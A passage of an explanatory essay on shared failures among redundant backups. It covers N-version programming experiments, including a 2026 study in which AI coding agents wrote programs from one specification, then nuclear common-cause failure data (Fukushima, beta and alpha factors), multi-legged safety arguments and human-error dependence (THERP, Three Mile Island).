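Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Their main complaint was that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process, with too little testing and no proper rules for development, and so had not tested N-version programming at all. They argued that better discipline would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results.

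Nearly five years after first presenting their result, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. They also pointed out that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and never tested whether the failures were independent. In the latest UCLA experiment, programmers had worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ.

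Joseph also objected to counting a failure whenever a majority of programs is wrong, because the system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong programs agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it should. That is right for an aircraft in flight. But Joseph's distinction matters for a railway that can turn its signals red when the programs disagree, because this is much less dangerous than acting on a wrong answer they agree on.

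The best argument for Knight and Leveson's conclusion is that others got the same result. NASA funded an experiment in which students at four universities wrote 20 programs for an aircraft navigation instrument, using methods close to UCLA's. The research group, which included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

The critics were probably right that better development leaves fewer shared faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, counts eight sets of similar faults in the 1986 experiment and seven in NASA's, but two in each of two later experiments with stricter procedures. The later experiments had only 6 and 12 programs, so a fault also had fewer chances to recur.

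*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) later provided better evidence for Lyu's side. Thirty-four student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same navigation instrument, and the acceptance test had about 1,200 inputs instead of 200. On 100,000 further inputs, only four of the programs ever failed. If their failures were independent, their failure rates would predict about 63 joint failures, and there were 57. That agreement is partly luck, since one pair failed together 25 times when independence would predict eight, and another pair never failed together when independence would predict 17. Four faulty programs are also too few to support a firm conclusion. But heavy testing had left very few inputs on which any of the programs failed, together or separately.

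### Shared difficulty in one formula

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned the idea of shared difficulty into a formula.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and pick one at random. Let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on input x. If every programmer handles x correctly, θ(x) is 0, and if half of them get it wrong, it is 0.5. Now pick two programs separately. For a given x they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs, weighted by how often each one arrives, gives

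P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])². The first term on the right, (E[θ])², is the result if the programs failed independently. The variance is the excess over that result, and it is zero only if every input that arrives is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on all the others. A program then fails on one input in a thousand overall, and independence would make two programs fail together on one in a million. But both can fail only on the hard 1%, where they do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1. The true rate is

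0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Once one program has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the chance that the other fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

High failure rates do not cause correlation by themselves. Eckhardt and Lee describe two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. The coins land tails together 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected if they were independent. Reliable programs can be much further from independence than this when their few failures all occur on a few hard inputs.

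Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case of majority voting in which programs fail on about one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs.

Adding programs to a majority vote can even make it less reliable. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three programs fails 64.8% of the time, and a vote of very many programs almost always fails. Voting helps on average as long as no more than half of the programmers get any given input wrong.

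This theory doesn't fully explain the 1986 result. Bishop describes another source of correlation, called error masking, which doesn't require the programs to share a mistake. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any one of several checks is positive. A mistake in one check can then change the answer only when all the other checks are negative. If that happens on a tenth of inputs, mistakes in two programs' versions of that check can change their answers only on that same tenth, so even unrelated mistakes cause joint failures ten times as often as they would if the failures were independent. The interceptor task has many conditions of this form, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case, which is a good reason not to expect the same tenfold excess from other software. Masking can't fully explain correlated failures, though, because the NASA task allowed little masking and its programs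 still failed together.

### Making the programs differ on purpose

A manager can seek diversity by giving the teams different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the formula to this case. Method A has its own difficulty function θ_A, method B has θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

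Two programs written by different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because a covariance can be negative, while a variance cannot. In the example above, suppose that method B also has a 10% failure rate on 1% of inputs. If these are the same inputs as for method A, the programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If half of them are the same, the programs fail together on one in 20,000, and if none are, they never fail together.

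Mixing methods gives some protection even when the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the probability that an A program and a B program fail together is at most the average of the probabilities for two A programs and for two B programs. The mixed pair can still fail together more often than two A programs if B is a worse method.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority voting has no such guarantee. Suppose three rare inputs each arrive 1% of the time. Programs written by method A always fail on the first and second, those by method B on the second and third, and those by method C on the first and third, so every program fails 2% of the time. A majority vote of three A programs also fails 2% of the time, but a vote of one program of each kind fails 3% of the time, because two of the three programs fail on each rare input.

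Researchers have found negatively correlated failures in practice, but only in special cases. Bishop reports one case from a reactor-protection project. A fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong at once. Nobody had planned this, and it could only be discovered by examining the faults.

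### The experiment with AI coding agents

AI has made it easy to produce many programs from one specification. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it write files, run code and correct its own errors. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts.

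As in 1986, a program had to get 200 random inputs right to take part, and 48 of the 69 did. Of the 21 that didn't, 12 never produced the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. The 48 then ran on the same million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.20). The excess was larger among programs written in the same language. The Python programs failed together 17 times as often as independent ones would, and the Pascal programs 155 times as often.

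Changing the programming language or the agent reduced shared failures only a little. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different ones (55%). Failures were not positively correlated in 50 of those 158 pairs, and none of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance test failed at all. But Ron and colleagues say that, in terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, switching between agents, models and languages does not amount to using fundamentally different methods. Language models also share errors when they answer questions or make forecasts, and these agents were trained on overlapping data.

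Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. A program should find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many found the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.01) and (2, 0), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 50.

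In two other conditions, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The two readings give the same result in exact arithmetic but not after rounding, much like the comparison of cosines that four students got wrong in 1986. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits the angle errors, but the mistake with circles looks like an ordinary geometry error.

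Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio, and 11,844 trios never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The published totals allow a closer look. They fit one simple pattern exactly, in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on ten more. The number of trios with at least two of the 18 is 5,406, and another 46 contain both of the other two. Together these make 5,452, which is exactly the number of trios that failed. The average also comes out right:

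(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) ÷ 17,296 ≈ 130.99.

So nearly all of the failures that remained after voting came from a single group of programs. A vote failed whenever most of the agents' programs in it belonged to this group.

| Over a million inputs | 1986, students | 2026, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program | about 700 | 387 |
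| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Failures of the average trio | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The average agent's program was more reliable than the average student's, but when programs voted in groups of three, the average trio of agents' programs failed more than three times as often as the average trio of students' programs. The agents look closer to independence if we count joint failures, with 3.7 times as many as independence would predict, compared with ten times for the students. Voting is a better measure of the harm, because the count of joint failures includes an input only once whether two programs fail on it or 18 do. The comparison between agents and students is rough because the two sets of random inputs were different.

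The benefit of voting in 2026 also depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would fall to about 173, while the average for trios would rise slightly, from 131 to about 136. Voting is very good at overruling one unusually bad program, but it did much less to correct the mistake that 18 programs shared.

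These results come from one task, with one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so another run could give quite different numbers. The specification has also been public for decades, and the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

### Whether redundancy pays anyway

Programs can be worth combining even if they don't fail independently. The average trio of the 1986 programs was about 19 times as reliable as the average single program, though it would have been more than 600 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently.

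In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that running several ordinary programs and voting on their outputs is more cost-effective than building one excellent program. He reasoned that voting improves reliability by more than the gap between ordinary and state-of-the-art software. He also expected this advantage to grow as programs improve.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, doubted that last step. They removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time, to imitate better development. The gain fell from 19 times to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. The NASA data showed the opposite trend. A trio was 64 times as reliable as a single program under conditions where single programs failed about 6,400 times in a million, but about twice as reliable where they failed 38 times in a million. Littlewood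 and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend a new project will follow.

The gain might shrink because testing may remove the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that everybody makes, including the people who write the tests. Bishop reports that 12 of the 104 faults in a German experiment on reactor protection came from the specification and were likely to affect several programs. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of those 12. The programs were much better afterwards, but 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification.

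*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites an analysis by Lui Sha which found that a fixed budget is almost always better spent on one reliable program than on three that vote. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 for another reason. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and they catch mistakes in the requirements through that communication.

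Coding agents weaken Sha's argument, since another program now costs very little. They also make it easier to use extra programs to stop the system when they disagree, instead of having them vote. In 5,406 of the trios from 2026, at least two programs came from the group of 18, but in 4,590 of these the third program was right and was outvoted. If any disagreement had stopped the system, as it did on the Swedish railway, only the 816 trios made up entirely of programs from the group could have given a wrong answer on those 419 inputs without an alarm. The trio then becomes a backup arrangement, which works only where stopping is safe, and the system also stops whenever one bad program disagrees with two good ones.

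Developers can get much of the same benefit before anyone uses the software by running the programs against each other and investigating every disagreement. When the reactor-protection project with the 0s and 1s tried this, it found 31 of 33 distinct faults, according to Bishop. But the comparison also revealed that the finished programs the project had taken to be perfect all contained the same mistake, because the acceptance test they had passed was wrong.

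## Backup systems in nuclear power plants

Machines can fail together simply because of where they are placed. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and cooling requires electricity, so every plant has emergency generators in case the grid fails. These generators are part of defence in depth, an approach that AI companies now invoke.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reports in its *Accident Review* that the three running reactors shut down safely and that the emergency generators started automatically and kept the cooling going. About 41 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami began to flood the site. Five of the six reactors lost alternating-current power within minutes, and three of them later melted down.

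After the wave, only one of the plant's thirteen emergency generators could supply power. Ten were water-cooled and stood in basements. Their cooling water came from outdoor pumps on the shore, so even a generator that stayed dry could not run for long once the wave had wrecked its pump.

The other three generators were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. According to TEPCO, Unit 2's air-cooled generator was on the ground floor of a separate building, but its switchgear, the equipment that connects a generator to whatever it powers, was in the basement below. The flood ruined the switchgear, so the generator could not deliver power even though it was undamaged. Unit 4 lost the use of its air-cooled generator in the same way. The switchgear for Unit 6's generator was inside the reactor building and stayed dry. According to a contributor to the Physics Forums thread *Fukushima Fukushima*,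 that generator could power pumps at Unit 5 as well as at Unit 6. Neither Unit 5 nor Unit 6 melted down.

The generators were backups for one another, but each one needed its engine, cooling and switchgear all to work. Unit 2's designers had given one generator a different cooling method and put it in a different building, but it still shared a weakness with the others through its switchgear. The earthquake both cut the grid connection, which made the generators necessary, and caused the tsunami that disabled them.

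### The beta factor

An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of several generators leaves all of this out. In 1975 Karl Fleming, then at the American company General Atomic, proposed correcting the result with the beta factor, or β, the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with its backups. Engineers still use his method. If a generator fails with probability Q when called on, the shared failures have probability βQ and the separate ones (1 − β)Q. Two generators fail together if the shared cause strikes or if both fail separately:

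P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose each generator fails once in 100 demands and 5% of its failures are shared. Then βQ is 0.0005, (1 − β)Q is 0.0095, and

0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.00059.

The pair fails about 5.9 times in 10,000 demands, where independence would predict once. More generators make the error much larger.

| Generators | Joint failures per million demands, if independent | The same, with 5% of failures shared |
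|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 590 |
| 3 | 1 | 501 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 500 |

A fourth generator adds very little reliability because a shared cause, such as a flood, can disable it along with the other three. A plant with three generators would gain more from reducing these shared causes. Cutting β from 5% to 2.5% would lower the figure from 501 to about 251.

If the plant needed both generators of a pair to work, the same shared causes would make the pair slightly more reliable. At least one of the two would fail on 1.94% of demands, compared with 1.99% if their failures were independent.

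The beta factor is appealing because analysts don't have to list the shared causes of failure. They can calculate the fraction of past failures that occurred in groups and apply it to a new plant. This is also the method's main weakness, because a fraction taken from old records cannot show whether a plant's seawall is too low for the next tsunami.

### Groups of three or more

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause takes out every component in the group. That is reasonable for a pair but often too pessimistic for a larger group, where a bad batch of parts might disable two generators out of four. The alpha-factor model, which American regulators use, allows for these cases. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define its parameters for a group of m components as

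αₖ = nₖ ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. If a group of three has 100 failure events, of which 97 affect one component, two affect two and one affects all three, then α₁ is 0.97, α₂ is 0.02 and α₃ is 0.01.

In current American estimates for groups of four emergency generators, 0.72% of failure-to-start events affect more than one generator, but only 0.12% affect all four. A beta-factor model that treated every shared failure as total would overstate the chance of losing all four to a shared cause by a factor of six.

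Alpha is a share of failure events, while beta is a share of one component's failures. An event that disables a pair counts as one event but two component failures, so the beta factor for a pair is between α₂ and nearly twice α₂, depending on how a plant tests its equipment. The official American tables set beta equal to α₂.

### What American plants have recorded

Those estimates come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with events going back to 1980. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) contains the latest full set of estimates for common-cause failure (CCF).

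Analysts read the failure reports that plants send to the NRC and to an industry body, looking for events that meet four conditions. At least two components in the same system of the same plant must have failed or deteriorated. These problems must have occurred close enough together in time to threaten the system's function. They must have a shared cause, and some link must have exposed the components to it. That cause must not be the failure of other equipment, such as a cooling pump whose failure stops a generator, because analysts model that kind of dependence directly.

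Many real events are less clear-cut than a pair of failed generators, so analysts give them partial weight. Three pumps that have deteriorated but still run might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. An event is "complete" only if every component in the group failed outright, the failures happened at effectively the same time, and the cause was certainly shared.

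The shared fraction differs greatly between kinds of equipment. These are the estimates for a pair, based mainly on failures from 2006 to 2020.

| Equipment and type of failure | Share of failure events that affect both |
|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators fail to start | 0.8% |
| Emergency diesel generators fail to keep running | 1.4% |
| Motor-driven pumps fail to start, all systems | 1.1% |
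| Motor-driven pumps fail to start, auxiliary feedwater | 3.7% |
| Power-operated relief valves fail to open | 3.1% |
| Air-operated valves fail to open, auxiliary feedwater | 4.8% |
| Service-water strainers clog for environmental reasons | 8.5% |
| Travelling screens clog in extreme conditions | 15.3% |

Auxiliary feedwater is reserve water for removing heat from the reactor, and travelling screens are moving meshes that keep debris out of the cooling water. The last five rows are from Ma and Kvarfordt's list of the highest values, so they are not typical of all valves or pumps. For equipment in general, the starting estimate is about 2%. Screens have the worst result, which makes sense because two screens side by side filter the same water.

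If 0.8% of failures are shared, as measured, rather than 5%, two generators that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together about 1.8 times in 10,000, less than twice the rate for independent generators. Three generators would fail together about 84 times in a million if every shared failure took out all of them, which is 84 times the independent rate. A small fraction of shared failures can therefore be tolerable for a pair but greatly increase the failure rate of a larger group.

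Design faults, which include errors in manufacture and installation, caused the largest number of shared failures between 1997 and 2020. Human error came second, mostly in maintenance and procedures, though people also make mistakes when they check one another's work. Among complete failures, however, environmental causes were slightly more common than human error or design faults. Flawed designs often slightly degrade several components, while debris or extreme weather is more likely to stop all of them at once.

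Knowing why one component failed therefore helps in estimating whether others have failed too. Ma and colleagues calculated separate alpha factors for each group of causes. When a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the chance that the failure involves both pumps is 1.1% across all causes. The chance is 3.5% if the cause was environmental and 1.5% if it was a design fault. They advise against using these figures to assess particular incidents, because each figure combines data from dissimilar equipment and the cause categories often do not match what went wrong.

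Shared failures have become much rarer. American plants recorded 164 of them from 1997 to 2001, or 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. Complete failures fell from five a year to one every two years. The number of reactors fell by only about a tenth over that time, so closures explain little of the drop. Individual failures may have become rarer too, but shared failures declined faster. The general estimate of the shared fraction for a pair was 4.1% with data from 1991 to 2005 and 2.05% with data from 1997 to 2015.

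### Keeping backups apart and different

Engineers have a standard set of defences, each of which works against only some shared causes of failure. According to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), from the British Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), redundancy, which means having spare components, protects against random failures, but a plant needs diversity and segregation to protect against common causes.

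Segregation puts walls, distance or height between backups so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all. It has to cover everything each backup needs to work. At Fukushima, Unit 2's air-cooled generator was well separated from the others, but its switchgear was below ground like theirs. ONR now asks designers to ensure that emergency power or water supplies can survive the faults they are meant to handle.

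Separation doesn't protect against a design error, because every system built to that design shares it. Diversity can help, and ONR's examples include different working principles, design teams, manufacturers, sizes and operating conditions. Some of these help more than others. The NRC warns its analysts that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Similarly, AI coding agents made many of the same mistakes after the programming language was changed. A steam-driven pump and an electric pump provide more diversity, because a power cut stops only the electric one. ONR also wants the most important safety systems to detect a fault in more than one way, preferably by measuring different things, such as temperature and pressure.

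Maintenance can introduce the same fault into components that were working. A crew that installs the wrong part in one backup generator in the morning may make the same mistake on the other in the afternoon. Plants can avoid this by servicing the generators at different times, testing the first before servicing the second, and ideally using different crews.

Staggered testing also finds shared faults sooner. Suppose a plant tests each of its two generators every four weeks, and a hidden fault, such as contaminated fuel, disables both. If the plant tests them on the same day, it goes an average of two weeks without a working backup before it finds the fault. Testing them two weeks apart cuts the average to one week with the same number of tests, provided that staff check the second generator as soon as the first one fails its test.

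For each event in the American database, analysts judge which defence might have prevented it. They most often chose better maintenance, followed by changes to how components connect, closer monitoring, and diversity. For complete failures, maintenance again came first, then monitoring and diversity. These judgments were made after the event, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of plants with and without each defence would be, but they suggest that a plant can prevent many shared failures without buying a second kind of machine.

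### A ceiling on reliability claims

Even when a designer has taken all these precautions, ONR limits how low a failure rate they can claim. Its 2014 principles, revised in 2020, state that claims for common-cause failure in general "should not be better than one failure per 100 000 demands". ONR describes this figure as its own judgement of the best that current data and methods could support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

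The limit matters when the components are very reliable. Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a billion demands if their failures were independent. With a beta factor of 0.5%, they would fail together about five times in a million. ONR would normally not accept a claimed rate below ten in a million, however many more systems the designer added. The limit hardly matters for the generators in the example above, because their shared failures are already far more frequent.

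ONR allows exceptions when the data are unusually good. Otherwise, a designer who needs a lower failure rate must provide at least two independent safety measures, using diversity and segregation. The designer must then show that the two measures do not share causes of failure. This is usually easier to argue about a system of control rods and a system that injects neutron-absorbing liquid than about three identical pumps.

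The figure may be moved or dropped. In July 2026, ONR published a shorter draft of the principles for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), and its principle on common-cause failure contains no figure. The draft keeps the reasoning that shared causes limit the reliability of a redundant system and that adding more copies does not raise that limit. ONR (2026) explains that the revision separates its main expectations from detailed guidance, so the figure could reappear in the guidance. ONR aims to publish the final version in December 2026.

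### Two lines of argument

Some claims are hard to support with failure records. New safety software has no history, and its faults are design mistakes that every copy contains. The nuclear industry usually supports such claims with two separate lines of argument, called legs. Under ONR's draft, the legs for programmable safety systems are good production methods, which should keep faults out, and an independent assessment of both the process and the finished system.

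A second argument for a claim can work like backup equipment, so that if the first is wrong, the second may still hold. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* compares this to not putting all your eggs in one basket. But two arguments, like backup equipment, can fail together. If the software's developers and assessors both rely on a specification that leaves out a dangerous situation, both may approve a system that cannot handle it.

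Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe, and that two arguments for its safety each approve every safe system and 10% of unsafe ones. After one approval, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 1.1%. If the two arguments fail independently, a second approval cuts that chance to about a tenth, or 0.11%. If half of each argument's wrong approvals come from the same faulty specification, the second approval only roughly halves the chance, to 0.58%.

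Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, studied the question with a probability model of an idealised safety system. One leg of the argument was statistical testing, and the other was verification, which means checking the software against its specification. In an example they considered reasonably plausible, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than multiplying two small doubts would give.

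They also found something odder. A second leg that turns out entirely favourable can sometimes leave an assessor less confident than before.

This can happen when the legs share an assumption. Suppose reviewers have checked a program against its specification, and the claim is that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The only remaining doubt is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong and the claim false. Testers now run the program 5,000 times and take the correct answers from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the tests contain the same error and the program passes every one. If it is right, suppose the program fails once in 5,000 demands, which is easily good enough for the claim. It then has only a 37% chance of getting through all the tests without a failure. So a perfect score is more likely if the specification is wrong, and the doubt after seeing one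 is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23,

or 23%, more than twice what it was before the tests.

Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. The example depends on testers having no other source of correct answers, but a sensible assessor would find one. The practical lesson is to identify what both arguments assume and check it separately, since a third argument built on the same specification would add little.

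### Sparse data and causes nobody has seen

The nuclear industry has better records of shared failures than almost any other industry, but they still contain few cases. The estimate for generators that fail to start is based on about 153 separate failures and one shared failure in fifteen years. To get a usable number, Ma and Kvarfordt combine these counts with a starting estimate based on data from all kinds of equipment. Their result is 0.8%, with a 90% range of 0.09% to 2.2%.

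That uncertainty matters more as the number of backups grows. For two generators that each fail once in 100 demands, the range gives a joint failure rate of 110 to 310 in a million. For three, it gives 10 to 217 in a million if a shared failure disables all of them. The shared fraction is the number the engineers know least about, and with three generators it accounts for nearly all the risk.

The estimates for larger groups also rely a good deal on judgement. The single shared failure to start counts as the loss of both generators in a pair. To apply it to a group of three, the analysts count it as half a double failure and half a triple one, in effect assuming that a third generator would have had a 50% chance of failing too. An earlier version of the method assumed 85%, which they later judged very conservative.

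Ma and colleagues warn that shared failures are becoming so rare that the estimates will get harder to make, and that the industry may need a new method. The next update, planned for 2026, will start from a separate estimate for each type of equipment. For generators, pumps and some other equipment, this change lowers the results by 10% to 70%, even though the recorded failures are the same.

Testing is also too slow to confirm very low rates of joint failure. To be 95% confident that a pair fails together no more than once in 100,000 demands, engineers would need about 300,000 demands without a joint failure. A hundred plants that each tested a pair once a month would take 250 years to reach that number. ONR therefore has good reason to treat its limit as a judgement.

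More data of the same kind would not help with causes that have never occurred. Digital control systems are one concern because identical software in every backup can contain the same error. Idaho National Laboratory only recently began to explore whether operating records can yield estimates for these systems.

The database also counts failures one reactor at a time. Some plant models apply its figures to generators at neighbouring reactors. Critics say this is too pessimistic because equipment at different reactors probably has less in common. They may be right about bad parts and maintenance errors, but the Fukushima flood knocked out generators at all six reactors. The American records would not include that flood because it happened in Japan. The laboratory is now planning a study of failures across whole sites.

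## One person checking another's work

Power plants also use people as backups for one another. A technician reopens a valve after a test, for example, and an inspector confirms that it is open. The valve stays shut only if the technician forgets it and the inspector fails to notice. If the technician forgets one valve in 100 and the inspector misses one mistake in ten, one valve in 1,000 stays shut. That multiplication is right only if the inspector, under actual working conditions, misses one in ten of the mistakes this particular technician makes.

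Engineers usually estimate this with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out for the NRC in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which appeared as a draft in 1980 and in its final edition in 1983.

### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann start with N, the probability that somebody gets a task wrong when no earlier task influences it. They raise this probability if the previous person failed, according to one of five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas from the final edition. The last two columns below use an N of 0.01 for both people.

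| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs once the first has | With N = 0.01 | Both err, per 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 15% | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

As Yang and Park point out, these are all versions of one formula,

P(second errs, given that the first has) = a + (1 − a)N,

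where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The number a works much like the beta factor for equipment. In a fraction a of the first person's errors the second person is bound to err too, and in the rest the second person errs at the ordinary rate. High dependence therefore means that two people share about half of their failures, whereas American emergency generators share only about 1% of their failures to start.

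At the higher levels of dependence, making both people more careful helps less than it would if they were independent. If N falls from 1% to 0.1%, the joint error rate falls a hundredfold for independent people but only tenfold under high dependence.

Dependence helps when both tasks have to go right, as it does with equipment. High dependence cuts the chance that at least one task goes wrong from 2% to 1.5% when N is 0.01, according to the handbook's formulas for success.

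### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to assume more dependence between two tasks that are close together in time or space, or that the operator thinks of as one job. The same applies to people with similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who can't decide between two levels of dependence should use the higher one, and should reconsider the estimate if the joint error rate looks suspiciously low.

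Their best illustration is somebody filling in a tax return. If he adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, dependence is high. If he adds from the bottom the second time, dependence is low but not zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and will misread it both times. If he waits a day and starts again, his second calculation is essentially independent of the first. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again, so dependence for that kind of mistake is still high or complete.

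The analysts sometimes estimated the conditional probability directly and then looked for the level that matched. They did this for a plant where somebody had to switch on the auxiliary feedwater, the reserve cooling water, by hand. They estimated that the regular operator would fail to do so within 15 minutes 1% of the time. They gave the shift supervisor a 50% chance of missing it as well, so having the supervisor as a backup only halved the failure rate. They estimated that assigning the task to an operator with very little else to do would cut the rate to 0.1% even without the supervisor, a much larger reduction than the supervisor provided.

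### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann chose the levels mostly by judgement. They considered a logarithmic scale, but it gave unrealistically low joint error rates. They also tried spacing the intermediate levels evenly, at about 25%, 50% and 75%, but decided this made too large a jump between zero and low dependence. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50% because these produced believable results. They acknowledged relying on judgement, and wrote that analysts should use real data instead whenever they had any.

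According to Yang and Park, the industry has used the formulas unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments in which students operated a simplified nuclear simulator. In their eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from 20% to 100%, so every value was above the handbook's moderate level.

Those figures are probably too high. Each is based on only one or two students who failed both actions, and a pair of actions that no student failed together would not appear among them. Yang and Park also assumed a basic error rate of 0.1%, although students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. If the true basic rate were 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. The experiment measured successive actions by one person, who carries the same misunderstandings from step to step, so it provides little evidence about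 a second person.

The NRC published a newer dependence model in 2021, in which analysts ask how the first failure changes the situation for the next action, for instance by affecting what people notice or how they interpret it. This is a better question than whether dependence feels moderate or high, but answering it still takes judgement.

### Two closed valves at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because a valve in each of the two lines was closed. Staff had most likely closed both valves for a test about 42 hours earlier and not reopened them, though nobody established this for certain.

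The two lines were backups for each other, but one test involved both. If a worker forgets to reopen each valve 1% of the time and the lapses are independent, he forgets both once in 10,000 tests, compared with once in 100 if he thinks of reopening the pair as a single step. These rates are illustrative, but Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming complete dependence for valves that operators treat as a unit.

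Swain and Guttmann doubt the popular explanation that nobody noticed the closed valves because a maintenance tag was hanging over the indicator lights. Operators testified that a tag hid the light for one valve, but the lights for the other valve were visible and also showed that it was closed. The control room had hundreds of similar lights, and operators assumed they were correct unless something made them suspicious. The plant had no systematic check of valve positions when shifts changed.

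Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator looking over the panels at the start of a shift had a 99% chance of missing the lights. Four crews had that opportunity before the accident, so the chance that at least one of them noticed was

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04.

This calculation assumes the crews were independent, which overstates the chance because they all habitually trusted the lights. If the crews had always succeeded or failed together, the chance would have been 1%. Correlation makes little practical difference here because each check was so unlikely to work that even four independent checks would not be much better than one.

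The main problem behind the meltdown was a different valve, which had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. An operator found and opened the closed valves about eight minutes into the accident, and the official inquiry concluded that the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

### How good a checker is

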